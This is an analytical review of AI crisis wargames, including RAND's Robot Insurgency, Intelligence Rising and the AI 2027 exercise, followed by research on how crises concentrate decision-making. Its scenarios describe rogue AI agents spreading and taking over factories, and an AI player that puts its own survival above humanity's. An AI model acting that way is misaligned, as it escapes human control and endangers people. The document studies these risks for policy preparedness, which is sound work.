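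The players have to recommend a response before they know who or what caused the attack. They can consider military action against a state that seems to be involved, or shutting down digital systems in case AI agents are spreading through them. Some of these responses rule each other out. If China launched the attack, the players might want to move forces towards Taiwan before China does, but if an AI is acting by itself, they need China's help immediately to lock down the networks it is using. The players also have to suggest how to prevent another attack.

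The second briefing, set a week later, confirms that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, have spread worldwide and are taking over factories. RAND wrote this development beforehand, so the agents spread whether the committee chose to confront China, work with it or wait for more evidence. Nobody plays the president, the Chinese government or the companies that own the robots, so none of them can reject the committee's advice.

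Gruetzemacher and colleagues distinguish tabletop exercises from "decision games", which take an hour or two and use the players' choices for discussion without changing the story. By that definition RAND's exercise is closer to a decision game, though RAND calls it a tabletop exercise. The format suits RAND's purpose, because RAND is less interested in whether the committee picks the right option than in what its members find they lack. Notetakers record which questions the players could not answer, which capabilities they wished the government had, and which "playbooks", or ready-made plans, they wanted.

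RAND has used the format for very different events. Girven, describing the programme for RAND's centre on the geopolitics of AGI, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year and more than 1,400 hours of players' time. At two hours a run, that is an average of thirteen or fourteen players. In one scenario, Two Moonshots, China announces a $200 billion effort to reach AGI within twelve months, and an American company then claims to have already done so and asks Washington for immediate support. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the total at "hundreds" of simulations.

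Other organisations' exercises begin with a similar emergency. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, gave players ambiguous intelligence that a leading AI company might have lost control of a system. IST's *Responding to the Unknown* describes the scenario as "time-sensitive". It expands to include signs of foreign interference and the possible discovery of AGI.

### Why RAND starts with a crisis

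RAND chose this format because Smith and colleagues expect American policy on AGI to develop through crises and particular incidents that demand a response. They argue that AGI could affect so much, in ways so hard to predict, that the government is unlikely to deal with it mainly through policy made in advance. Officials who cannot write the right law today can still prepare for those moments, for example by planning how to switch off vulnerable machines or finding out which companies they would need to call.

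The expectation that crises will shape AI policy is a good reason to rehearse emergencies. Even someone who hopes that Congress will act early might want a plan in case it doesn't. But this expectation gives little indication of where the response will be made. An incident could first become a problem for a company's board, a state regulator or a judge, and they might settle most of it before the cabinet met. RAND uses the Principals Committee because it is asking how the federal government should prepare, which is reasonable for a think tank that advises that government. An exercise set in a boardroom would fit the same expectation equally well.

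### Four teams and a roll of the dice

Intelligence Rising has no committee and covers years instead of a week. Two teams play governments, usually those of the United States and China, and two play large technology companies such as Microsoft, Alphabet, Tencent or Baidu. A game normally has eight to twelve players, with two or three on each team. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report on 43 games that took almost 200 hours, an average of between four and five hours each.

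Each turn represents about two years and runs roughly as follows:

1. The teams negotiate with one another.
2. Each team chooses two policy actions, which can be almost anything the players think of. A government might regulate a product or spy on a rival, and a company might lobby a government or hire away a competitor's researchers.
3. Each team also divides its research capacity among projects on a "technology tree", a chart showing which advances have to come before others.
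4. The teams commit to their moves without knowing what the others have chosen that turn. They can keep their policy actions or their research secret.
5. The facilitator works out the results of all the moves together, sometimes by rolling dice, and describes the new state of the world.

Each team can take only two actions per turn, so it has to choose which problems to address. A government that uses one on an election and the other on Taiwan can't act on AI safety until the next turn, however worried its players are. Teams also have scores for money, military strength, cyber power and "soft power" (influence without force), which they use to get their policies through.

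The technology tree has two branches, one for AI that handles language and models the world and one for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex settings. Both lead through four levels to what the designers call radically transformative AI, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. New AI products create "concerns", which are harmful effects that the teams can try to reduce. Global stability has a separate score, which starts at seven out of ten.

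When a team is ready to deploy the most advanced AI, the facilitator almost always asks whether it would prefer to wait. If it goes ahead, a dice roll determines whether the system is safe. If several teams deploy in the same turn, each rolls separately, and one unsafe system is enough to give everyone a bad ending. A team usually has to roll even when the players have agreed to slow down until they can verify safety with great confidence. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call leaving humanity's survival to dice "something that we should all find unacceptable".

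The teams cannot simply give one another orders. If they sign a treaty, the facilitator may ask each team in secret whether it is complying, and cheating is harder if the players have put effort into inspections. An American government team that tries to nationalise a company may have to pass extra tests representing opposition in Congress and challenges in court. Congress and the courts appear only as obstacles and have no players, but this is still more demanding than RAND's exercise, where the committee's recommendation never meets resistance.

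Intelligence Rising is closer to the missile crisis as a whole than to the ExComm. Kennedy and Khrushchev each had to act without knowing what the other would do next, and neither could command the other. The game adds two companies, which have the research capacity that the governments want to control.

### How eight characters came to stand for everyone

In the game's first two years, before it had four teams, Avin and colleagues held more than thirty sessions with between 3 and 70 people. Players picked their own roles and could try anything. They played health officials, weapons makers, academics, campaign groups, the European Union and the United Nations. The designers wrote at the time that it was still unclear which organisations would matter for AI.

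They then built a version with eight characters: the Chinese president and defence minister, the American president and defence secretary, and the chief executive and head of AI research at both Tencent and Alphabet. Later versions kept the four teams. Much of this work took place at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). According to CSER's page *Intelligence Rising*, setting the roles and rules in advance made sessions more consistent, helped a wider range of people participate fully and required less expertise from the facilitator.

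Gruetzemacher and colleagues also defend the small cast as realistic. Training the best models takes enormous amounts of computing power, and top researchers prefer to work alongside each other, so a few companies and the states that govern them have much more influence than anyone else. The early games seemed to support this. Teams without advanced AI research or the authority to govern it could do very little and rarely changed how a game developed or ended. The designers accept that an exercise with more parties would be worth running, but suspect that the extra players might make only a small difference.

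Those early games had no fixed rules for what a campaign group or a UN agency could achieve. The facilitator decided, and Avin and colleagues acknowledge that the results "depended heavily" on that person's picture of the world. A facilitator who thinks that campaigners have little power over technology companies will tend to rule that their campaigns fail, which makes the campaigners seem not to matter. The early games are weak evidence for the designers' view of who has power, because that view helped to produce the results. The view may still be right, and the designers' argument for it from computing costs is strong.

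### The AI gets a player

The AI Futures Project's exercise is a playable version of *AI 2027*. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler describes playing it with about a dozen people around a conference table. One played the US president and another the president's chief of staff. A single man represented everyone working on AI safety. Someone from the *AI 2027* team ran the session. Each round took half an hour and covered a few months of the story.

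Adler played the AI and began by rolling dice to decide its values, because the project's researchers think nobody yet knows how to give an AI the values its developers intend. His roll produced a system that would choose its own survival over humanity's good if it had to, though it was not evil. The AI became more capable each round and better at training its successors.

Because a player controls the AI, it can react to the committee's decisions, unlike the rogue AI in RAND's exercise. This also avoids the weakness of the slowdown ending in *AI 2027*, where Agent-4 does not resist. But the player can only be as clever as a person. Adler points out that a real superintelligence would come up with better plans than his, so the other players probably face an easier opponent than they should.

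The exercise does not require a committee to vote, and the other players pursue the goals of the characters they represent. Some sessions change which player is most cautious. In one variant, the Chinese government is competent and determined to prevent an AI takeover, while most other players behave roughly as people expect their real counterparts to behave. That session began about nine months before superintelligence arrived, which left China little time to persuade anyone.

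The story and the exercise have also influenced each other. The summary of *AI 2027* that Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum lists wargames among the story's sources, and the exercise now takes its pace from the story. A mistake about how fast events will move could therefore persist in both. If players in a later session found the timetable convincing, that would be poor evidence for it, because they would have spent the day following it.

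### What the rules decide for the players

A player in RAND's exercise who thinks the company's board should settle a crisis over a new model can argue for that, but she cannot find out what the board would do, and the facilitator will still ask what to tell the president. An Intelligence Rising player who expects start-ups to matter most has a similar problem, because start-ups appear only as outside shocks. Gruetzemacher and colleagues count this as a limitation, noting that small companies were producing some of the most innovative AI while the game concentrated on giants. They also note that the game handles firms promoting open-source models, such as Mistral and Meta, less well.

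The rules also put the players under time pressure. RAND's committee meets twice, a week apart in the story, and must reach a recommendation each time. It can advise the president to wait for better evidence, but the next briefing will arrive anyway. Intelligence Rising is deliberately designed so that companies move ahead and create problems for governments unless the governments regulate early or invest in anticipating developments. A government team that spends its first turns on other business will fall behind, even if its players believe that real regulators would keep up.

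The AI Futures Project goes further by basing its exercise's schedule on a particular forecast. A player who expects AI to improve slowly still has only half an hour to deal with several months of rapid progress, and may have to negotiate quickly over a danger he thinks is decades away.

Avin and colleagues chose a fast pace because they wanted the big, uncertain changes that role-play is good at exploring, a more dramatic setting, and practice for leaders who might face such decisions within a few decades. A short timeline also let players use the politics they already knew, as it does in RAND's exercise, whereas designers of a game set in 2100 would first have to invent its governments. Avin and colleagues told players after every game that the pace was an assumption. It was faster than their own median estimates at the time, but by 2025 they thought it was more accurate than they had expected.

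Practical limits also favour the committee format. RAND kept its exercise to two hours with no preparation so that it could run it many times for different audiences. For Robot Insurgency, it sought officials whose offices worked on AI or national security. It invited people from the departments of defence, state, the treasury and commerce and from the intelligence agencies, which are much the same institutions that would be represented at a real Principals Committee. It then filled the remaining places with analysts. Of the 50 people who played across the four runs, 17 were current or former government officials, and 11 of those were in one session.

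Familiar roles are also easier to play at short notice. Avin and colleagues found that many players had some idea of what an American president cares about and can do, but knew much less about a technology company's chief executive or head of research. A cabinet meeting is one of the few settings in which policy people can start arguing without a briefing. An exercise about boards, investors, insurers and regulators would need different players or a lot of reading beforehand.

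Every additional team also makes more work for the game master, who has to decide what its moves achieve and tell everybody else. One person can just about keep track of a few large actors. A commenter on *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* had played a 90-minute game and an AI Futures exercise of more than six hours. In both, the commenter wanted accurate responses to the players' more creative strategies, but felt that the game master had time only for quick, improvised rulings.

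A larger exercise could include more of the people who would be involved in a real decision. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe full-scale wargames that last several days or longer, with many facilitators and a separate group of adjudicators. The officials whom RAND wants to take part would have to give up most of a week. These wargames can also take months to more than a year to plan, and AI might change enough in that time to make the scenario out of date.

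## What have these exercises found, and what can they show?

In all four runs of RAND's Robot Insurgency, players on an imaginary Principals Committee could recommend almost anything to the president, but they wanted measures that people outside the committee would have to carry out. This is probably the most useful result of the AI exercises so far. The exercises are much weaker evidence about who will make the big decisions, because their designers choose the decision-makers before play begins.

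### Who attacked Los Angeles?

RAND ran Robot Insurgency over two months in 2025 with four very different groups.

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former senior officials ("principals") | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |

Junior analysts dominated the third group, while everyone in the fourth had worked in government. Yet Smith and colleagues found the same main worries in every run: who was behind the attack, whether another was coming, and what the government could switch off. Those worries apparently did not depend on seniority, although all four groups had heard much the same briefing, which may explain the similarity.

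In the first turn, before anyone knew who had killed the 26 people in Los Angeles, the players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. They said a Chinese attack would be an act of war. If a rogue AI was responsible, they would need Beijing's help, which they saw as incompatible with a military response against China. If terrorists were responsible, the players wanted a broad coalition that included China.

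The players therefore also looked for "no-regret" steps that would make sense whoever was guilty, such as strengthening the defences of military communications and isolating data centres that the attacker might have entered. But the fear of another attack pushed players towards more aggressive action, even when it would be disruptive. In 1962, by contrast, Kennedy's doubts about what he knew made him more inclined to wait.

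Every group wanted to shut down robots, vehicles and other machines that might be infected, but doubted that the government could. The players did not know which machines were in use or which were most vulnerable. When deciding what infrastructure to unplug, they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. The companies that make and operate the machines would have to help, and some of those companies are abroad. Players also asked whether a shutdown switch would still work on a machine that an attacker controlled, and some suggested building in physical switches. In two runs, players worried about how such switches would affect civil rights.

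The players learned from the second briefing that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible, but this didn't make the decision much easier. All four groups wanted to counterattack but didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and data networks the government would need to organise any response. Many players thought an effective response might be almost impossible by this stage.

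The players also needed knowledge the government lacked. Most experts on advanced AI work for private companies, and the owners of the affected networks would have the best information about what the agents were doing. Every group wanted China's cooperation, and players suggested setting up a private channel to Beijing before any such crisis. In two runs, the players disagreed about what ordinary people should do. Some wanted citizens to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that people would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

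### Other crises for the same committee

RAND ran Two Moonshots, its scenario about a race with China to AGI, six times. According to Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, the players disagreed about what coming second would mean. Those who feared falling behind China more than they feared AI wanted to speed up American work or hold back China's. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead in return for an understanding with Beijing.

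The players also disagreed about how much time they had, partly because they defined AGI differently. Some thought the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage, and they wanted a response so fast that Washington would have to cut short its normal procedures. The deadline therefore depended a good deal on how the players defined AGI, and on an American company's claim to have reached it, which the committee could not readily check. A cabinet that agreed beforehand on a definition and a way to check such claims might have more time to decide.

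Viral Uplift is the largest of these series, with ten runs and 119 players. In its scenario, a virus designed with AI escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) report in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* that the players debated whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people most likely to misuse them, and how far security should limit science and commerce. The players most wanted better biological surveillance and early warning, which laboratories and hospitals would have to operate long before the cabinet met.

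Some of these requests also appear in RAND's other work. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) recommends that the government widen its access to AI expertise and make critical infrastructure more resilient. The agreement is encouraging, but it comes from within one organisation.

### The rival nobody could call

The clearest test of a government's power over a company comes from three sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed them with the UK government's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the results.

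Criminals in the scenario are using FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The players' government has funded and publicly supported the model's developer. Acting against the company would mean admitting a failure of oversight and damaging a business the government regards as a national asset. The officials also had no independent way to test the model, so they relied on risk assessments from the company they might have to restrain.

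Even so, the government could press a company that depended on public money and support. It lost that leverage in the second turn, when a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model with few safety limits. Anyone could now run the rival model, so restricting FlowGPT would no longer keep the capability from criminals. The ministers found it harder to monitor the new model or add safeguards to it. They also turned their attention to protecting likely targets and working with allies.

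A developer that can't recall the model can't do what the cabinet needs even if it wants to obey, which is a more awkward problem than a company refusing an order. RAND wrote the rival's arrival into the scenario, so the sessions don't show how soon a government would face one, though they do show why the timing matters to a committee that plans to control a danger by controlling one company.

The officials also spent time debating whether they were in a crisis. They could not easily tell when a growing number of cyberattacks stopped being a routine problem for specialists and became a matter for the cabinet, and they wanted governments to agree on thresholds in advance. In fiction, the committee usually meets after somebody has decided that there is a crisis, but real officials could lose time making that decision, or different agencies could reach different conclusions.

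### Forty-three races

Gruetzemacher and colleagues reviewed their 43 games of Intelligence Rising from September 2020 to July 2024. The games usually became races. In them, technology companies told governments that safety mattered but often neglected it in their own research. The companies competed for researchers and computing power, and theft of AI models or research secrets was among the most common events.

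Several teams often reached the most advanced AI together on the final turn, which the facilitators call "winners take all rather than winner takes all". Because one unsafe system was enough to cause a bad ending, a government could not protect even its own citizens by stopping its own programme.

The teams often tried to negotiate just before this point, but under time pressure the American and Chinese teams usually failed to find terms both could accept. When they did reach a hurried agreement, somebody often broke it, and cyberattacks or fighting followed in the last minutes. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing. Promises that both countries would keep their independence made this less likely, but players found it difficult to make those promises credible, because a country with an overwhelming advantage might have little reason to keep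 them.

The better endings usually began much earlier, with several turns of building trust, joint work on safety, and treaties with serious inspections. A pause before AI reached the most advanced level also helped. But no team that was ready to deploy its most advanced system chose to wait over an immediate safety concern when the facilitator offered the choice.

The government also did not always take over the decision when the games reached a national emergency. Chinese companies usually acted closely with the Chinese state, and players sometimes nationalised them. Full nationalisation was rarer in the United States, where the government and the companies more often formed partnerships. The companies frequently kept the final say over deployment while the government provided military protection. American players very rarely used the Defense Production Act, which the president uses to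 merge rival projects in *AI 2027*.

These results partly reflect the game's extra hurdles for American nationalisation and its lack of start-up teams, a gap that the designers acknowledge. Adding more independent developers might have produced more simultaneous finishes, or it might have made agreements easier by reducing the power of the large companies. The forty-three games cannot show which would have happened, because they included only two governments and two large companies.

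### How good is the evidence?

The three people who reviewed Intelligence Rising had also designed it, run the games and written up the results. They had written records for only 17 of the 43 games. They had also prepared client reports for about a quarter of the games, but much of the review depends on memory. They report most of their findings as happening "often" or "usually", without a count.

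As a precaution, a fourth author, who had not run games, gave each of the three facilitators the records of their own sessions and asked them to list their conclusions separately. They then grouped the lists together. However, the facilitators had been exchanging lessons for years, so their agreement does not count as three independent confirmations. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge this and would like other teams to build their own games and compare results.

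A more basic problem is that some findings restate the rules. The review reports that companies usually outpaced governments, but the designers had built the game to make that likely. The result is still somewhat informative, because government players could have acted early and generally did not. But the designers chose how large the penalty for being slow would be. Similarly, the finding that a good treaty still left survival to chance follows from a rule that usually required a dice roll after the treaty.

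The players were not typical either. At least 39 of the 43 Intelligence Rising games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to be unusually concerned about AI risk. Most of the others were for groups that had asked to play, and about half of all the games took place in Britain. RAND chose its players for their careers and knowledge, and found some through recommendations from its own AI experts. That is a sensible way to collect informed ideas, but it shows little about how a cabinet of people less interested in AI would behave.

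Players' portrayals of other countries deserve particular caution. The Intelligence Rising facilitators came to see the Chinese government as generally more consistent than the American one in reducing the worst risks, but most of the people playing China were from Europe or the United States. The facilitators doubt that confident performances are accurate, and they found that even Americans struggled to switch between playing presidents of different parties.

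CSIS, a Washington think tank, tried a different solution in a July 2026 exercise described in its paper *Red Kraken*. An AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played Beijing, and a bipartisan group played Washington. Members of two House of Representatives committees took part. The agent's training may well cover more past operations than a human volunteer would know about, but it is unclear whether the agent would predict a Chinese leader's choice in a new kind of crisis.

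RAND's after-action reports have different limits. RAND analysts watched the sessions and then picked out the issues they thought were decisive. They also made small changes to Robot Insurgency between runs, so the four groups did not face exactly the same problem. No comparison group handled the attack without a committee or with more time. RAND plans further runs in which players may be able to trace the attack quickly. Comparing those with the first four could show whether better attribution changes what players recommend, which would be more informative than hearing again that they want it.

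The exercises also don't show how likely any of these crises is, even when the officials taking part find the scenario convincing. RAND's team chose a loss of control for Robot Insurgency because the harm could be very large, while accepting that nobody knew what form it might take.

### Why a committee in a game proves little about committees

However many times RAND ran Robot Insurgency, the advice to the president would come from a Principals Committee, because the facilitator convenes one at the start. In a real attack, a robot maker might switch off its fleet an hour after the first crash, a power company might disconnect itself, and a judge might block a federal order. The cabinet might then meet mainly to approve what others had already done. Nobody in the game can take those steps, so the results can't show how likely they are.

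RAND (2018) made the general point, in a guide for military planners, that participants in wargames typically act out a prescribed command structure rather than rigorously comparing it with alternatives. Prescribing the structure is reasonable for training a particular staff or finding gaps in their existing plan. It becomes a problem only when someone treats the structure as a finding of the exercise.

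The exercises can still provide evidence against the committee scene. RAND's format favours the view that a few officials can manage the crisis, since it includes only them and asks them for the answer. When those officials conclude that they cannot act without robot makers, network owners and China, their conclusion deserves more weight because it goes against the view the format favours, though it is still a judgement about powers they did not get to test.

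A workshop in Ottawa in March 2025 dealt with concentration more openly. Canada's Privy Council Office and the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank, brought together about 30 people from government, research and industry to discuss five possible futures for 2030 rather than respond to one emergency. In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota treat the number of leading developers, and the gap between them, as one of three main uncertainties. In their account, the main danger is war between the owners if there are several controllable superintelligences, and tyranny if there is only one. If people cannot control the systems, humanity's survival is at risk however many there are.

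Participants in the workshop could see how their priorities changed when power was more or less concentrated. Someone who has played on only one committee cannot make that comparison. The workshop could not determine which future was coming, and its organisers did not claim that it could.

### What games are good for

Thomas Schelling, who ran the Berlin games of 1961, gave the best-known defence of the method. However careful an analyst is, she cannot list the things that would never occur to her, but in a game another player may do one of them and she has to respond. This is a good argument for using games to discover possibilities, even if they do not forecast accurately.

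Later defenders make related claims. Crisis Response Journal's *Can wargaming help* presents games as a way to stress-test systems against dangers that spread from one area to another. Girven describes RAND's AI series as an inquiry into whether human institutions can learn faster than the technologies they build. On this view, a session succeeds if players discover in an afternoon that they lack a phone number, a legal power or a technical team they would need in a real emergency.

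Discoveries like these are easier to trust than a game's ending because people can check them outside the game. Officials can find out whether the government has a current list of networked robots, or whether anyone in Washington has a working channel to the right person in Beijing. If not, the gap is real, even though the cyberattack in Los Angeles was invented and the players were unusually interested in AI. The claim that late negotiations usually fail is harder to check because nobody has yet negotiated over a finished superintelligence.

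Games can also change what players believe. Gruetzemacher and colleagues saw participants become more willing to discuss rapid, radical change, and more aware that a rival could frustrate their plans. The facilitators formed these impressions during and just after play, and a separate research project is using surveys and interviews to study the effects properly. But a vivid game can make one chain of events seem more likely than it is, and players who have sat on a fictional crisis committee may later expect a real one to exist.

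### Exercises with more seats

Some newer exercises give the decision to people who don't sit on the Principals Committee. RAND has run a series with business and civil society leaders as players, according to Society Speaks' *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Business and Civil Society Scenario* (2026), a public discussion page about the resulting report. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026), a broader RAND study, draws on five tabletop exercises, interviews and earlier research. It starts from the view that governments alone are unlikely to manage the risks of transformative AI in time.

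The study's list of useful actions looks very different from Robot Insurgency's. AI developers and cloud providers could set up separate risk teams, with a formal way to take warnings to senior managers. A small firm that only uses AI could make an executive responsible for it, list its uses, and make sure a person can override the system where the consequences are serious. Large customers, investors and insurers could make safety a condition of doing business. Unions, employers and charities could help workers who lose their jobs and give the public reliable information.

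Cibralic and colleagues judge these steps to be possible under existing laws and market conditions. Most don't need a deadline or a meeting at which everyone agrees. For example, an insurer can refuse to cover a risky product, and a hospital can decide not to buy it. In the Principals Committee exercises, companies appear mainly as organisations that the government must contact once a crisis has started. Here, their decisions could prevent or cause the crisis months before a president hears about it.

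In exercises about shared incidents, participants have to decide whom to tell and how much to reveal while the facts are still scattered among several organisations. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held two such exercises on AI security incidents with government agencies and companies in 2024. It used them to develop a playbook for voluntary information sharing, which it published in January 2025. RAND's committee, by contrast, starts with a briefing that somebody has already assembled. The European officials also lacked the full facts, because they knew only what FlowGPT's developer had chosen to tell them.

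The method is also used outside AI. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation's *Dallas Strategic Simulation AAR* describes simulations that bring together business, government and community leaders to make decisions when "no single actor has the full picture". For instance, a local company may know that its deliveries have stopped when no official yet knows why.

These designs correct an omission in the committee format, but they are open to the same objection. If designers give insurers a seat, the players will probably find something for them to do, which would not prove that insurers matter in a real crisis. A fairer test would give the same incident to several groups organised in different ways. Some would start with a cabinet committee, and others with a company's board, its customers and its regulators in separate rooms, free to call the cabinet. Each arrangement would need many runs,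 because one forceful player can change a session. The organisers could then record who acted first, who refused to cooperate, and whose decision the others could not reverse.

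## Do crises usually move decisions into a small group?

Real crises are a rough substitute for that experiment, because governments, companies and emergency services have organised their responses in very different ways. Since the 1960s, political scientists have expected decisions in a crisis to move to a few people at the top. That seems broadly right for presidents facing a possible war. It is less accurate for disasters, riots and failing banks, where people outside the top group often act first or can refuse something the group needs.

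### Why authority should contract

The political scientist Charles Hermann made the classic case in a 1963 article, reprinted in Boin's *Crisis Management* (2008). He defined an organisational crisis as an event that threatens something the organisation values highly, leaves little time to respond and comes as a surprise. Later researchers have largely kept this definition, according to *Transboundary Crises Through the Eyes of Policymakers* (2014), although outside observers rather than policymakers have usually judged whether a situation fits it.

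Each feature gives people a reason to send decisions upwards. Under threat, junior staff don't want the responsibility. Hermann cites the sociologist Morris Janowitz, who found that as a military situation came to resemble a crisis, officers could more easily claim that new problems lay outside their jurisdiction and needed orders from above. Senior staff also want more control. Dean Pruitt found that in the US State Department, the more a problem endangered American objectives, the higher the rank of the official who approved the response. He also found that officials consulted fewer people when they were short of time. Because the event is a surprise, no prepared routine covers it, so somebody has to work out a new response.

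Hermann called the result a "contraction of authority", but he used the phrase for several different changes. Decisions might move to a higher rank, fewer people might share them, or the same people might have many more decisions to make. The last change would increase people's workload without moving decisions into a smaller group.

He also thought contraction often did harm. It puts more stress on the few people left in charge, who then consult others even less and cling to familiar options. People lower down hear little from above, come to see their orders as arbitrary, and start to act independently. After the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 in 1960, a small group met with President Eisenhower and agreed that only the State Department would comment. The White House press secretary learned of this too late to stop an announcement that NASA would also issue bulletins. In 1914 a French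 army commander at Charleroi ordered a retreat without telling his superiors, apparently because he expected them to forbid it.

The original thesis supports only part of the committee scene. Hermann expected fewer people to hold authority, but he also expected them to know less and to have more trouble getting others to comply. He offered his cases as illustrations, not proof, and some are doubtful examples of crises. One is a backlog of applications at the US Patent Office, which is very unlikely to have surprised anyone.

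Driskell and Salas describe the idea that stress concentrates control at the top as one of the most frequently cited in writing about organisations. Some good evidence supports it. *Models of crisis decision making and the 1990-91 Gulf War* finds that American presidents are most powerful in crises and when choosing among options, and that rivalry between government agencies matters less at such times. But it also finds that this rivalry best explains how officials draw up the options, so a president may choose alone from a list that others have fought over.

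A crisis could also concentrate authority in someone other than the person in charge. *The power dynamics of crisis decision-making teams* (Xue, 2022) distinguishes teams in which a crisis gives control to the leader from teams in which it gives control to the expert. In a technical emergency, the leader and the expert may well be different people.

### Where the pattern fails

Thirty years after Hermann's article, Paul 't Hart, Uriel Rosenthal and Alexander Kouzmin revisited the thesis. They accepted that it had "much credibility" for the crises in which researchers had first studied it, mostly those faced by American presidents and by the European rulers of 1914. They then looked at fires, riots, hostage-takings and accidents, and described seven other things that can happen.

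Decisions sometimes move away from central authorities that can't keep up with a crisis. Dutch police commanders facing riots in the early 1980s were supposed to request reinforcements through the mayor and the provincial governor, with the Home Office consulted before a final decision. Instead, they called other forces directly and got permission afterwards. In December 1975, while South Moluccan militants were holding a train at Wijster, sympathisers seized the Indonesian consulate in Amsterdam. Official plans put national judicial authorities in charge of terrorism, but ministers were already overwhelmed by the hijacking, so Amsterdam's mayor took a leading part in handling the consulate. After an explosion crippled Apollo 13 on its way to the Moon, flight managers at first wanted to carry on towards a landing. The astronauts had felt the jolt and had a better idea of how bad the damage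 was, and ground control gradually gave them a larger role in getting the ship home.

't Hart and colleagues put the American nuclear alert of 1973 in the same category, because President Nixon was absorbed in the Watergate scandal and left much of the crisis to Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser. This example is weaker. It is evidence against the idea that the president always decides, but it is little evidence against the idea that a small group does, since power passed only from the president to his adviser.

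Governments can also delegate authority in advance. A single command centre is an obvious target, so American presidents from Eisenhower onwards authorised some military commanders to launch a nuclear counterattack if a Soviet strike disabled Washington. The number of commanders and the exact conditions were secret.

In other crises a committee meets, but its members keep competing. Agencies know they could lose money or even be abolished if they perform poorly. 't Hart and colleagues argue that the crisis centre is then often just a meeting place where each agency promotes its own plan. They give the example of the American armed services, which competed destructively while planning the attempt to rescue the hostages in Iran.

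The 1985 Heysel stadium disaster in Brussels shows that important decisions in a crisis can be made below the top level of government. Liverpool supporters attacked Juventus supporters before the European Cup final, and the panic that followed killed 39 people. Belgium's interior minister stayed in his flat and let the authorities at the stadium decide whether to play the match, promising to take responsibility for their choice. They let it go ahead to gain time to bring in more police. The press and parliament condemned the minister for seeming indifferent, but he had sensibly reasoned that the people at the stadium could judge better than he could.

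The police at Heysel had the opposite problem. A rigid hierarchy left the decision with superiors who didn't know they needed to make one. For 25 minutes, officers beside the stand watched the fighting get worse. They had no specific orders, couldn't reach their commander, and weren't allowed to contact anyone above him.

Leaders can also freeze in a crisis. In 1966 Amsterdam's mayor received increasingly urgent notes that a crowd was turning on a newspaper's offices, but he neither acted nor told his advisers. The crowd of angry construction workers had left for lunch by the time anyone intervened.

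When events move very fast, people on the spot act because nobody else can. The fire at the Summerland leisure centre on the Isle of Man in 1973 killed 50 people and left no time to centralise decisions. In 1989, East German border guards opened the Berlin Wall when crowds overwhelmed them after an impromptu announcement on television.

Leaders sometimes avoid dealing with a crisis by insisting that it is someone else's responsibility. 't Hart and colleagues interpret the British government's handling of the 1984–85 miners' strike this way because treating the dispute as a matter of law and order passed much of the burden to the police.

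They suggest that the pattern depends on how much time people think they have and on how rigid the organisation was beforehand. They offer these predictions as hypotheses for others to test:

| Time available | Organisation before the crisis | At the top | On the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very little | Rigid hierarchy | Leaders try to centralise further | Paralysis |
| Very little | Flexible | Leaders let others act, or avoid responsibility | People on the spot take over |
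| More | Rigid hierarchy | Centralisation, with rivalry between agencies | Staff follow plans, with rivalry between agencies |
| More | Flexible | Leaders formally delegate, with rivalry between agencies | Different bodies respond in different ways, with rivalry between agencies |

In this table, only the rigid organisations centralise, and when time is very short their people on the ground may be unable to act at all. The evidence has much the same weakness as that in Hermann's article. 't Hart and colleagues looked for exceptions and found some good ones, which shows that centralisation isn't automatic but not how often it happens.

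### Who can commit the government?

Hermann later worked with Margaret Hermann on the more basic question of who actually makes a government's foreign policy decisions. *Who Makes Foreign Policy Decisions and How* (1989) uses the term "ultimate decision unit" for whoever can commit the government's resources and stop others in the government from reversing the choice.

Such a unit can take three forms: a predominant leader who can make the choice alone, a single group that decides together, or a coalition in which no person or body can commit the government without the others. The unit can change from one problem to the next and over time, so analysts have to identify it separately for each decision instead of inferring it from the constitution.

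Beasley, Kaarbo and colleagues (2001), in *People and Processes in Foreign Policymaking*, describe what happens when outsiders misjudge who makes a government's decisions. After Iranian students seized the American embassy in 1979, Washington thought it was dealing with one dominant leader, Ayatollah Khomeini. In their analysis, it faced a coalition of clerics, moderates, students and Khomeini, all of whom needed a say over the hostages to keep their standing at home, which helps explain Iran's erratic behaviour. In 1999, a group with both hardliners and moderates decided how China would respond to NATO's bombing of its embassy in Belgrade, although Jiang Zemin looked like a predominant leader like Mao.

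A coalition can easily fail to decide anything. In the Netherlands, supporters and opponents of American cruise missiles both had allies in the cabinet. One wing of a major governing party kept its leaders from accepting the missiles, and the government stayed deadlocked until opposition in the country died down.

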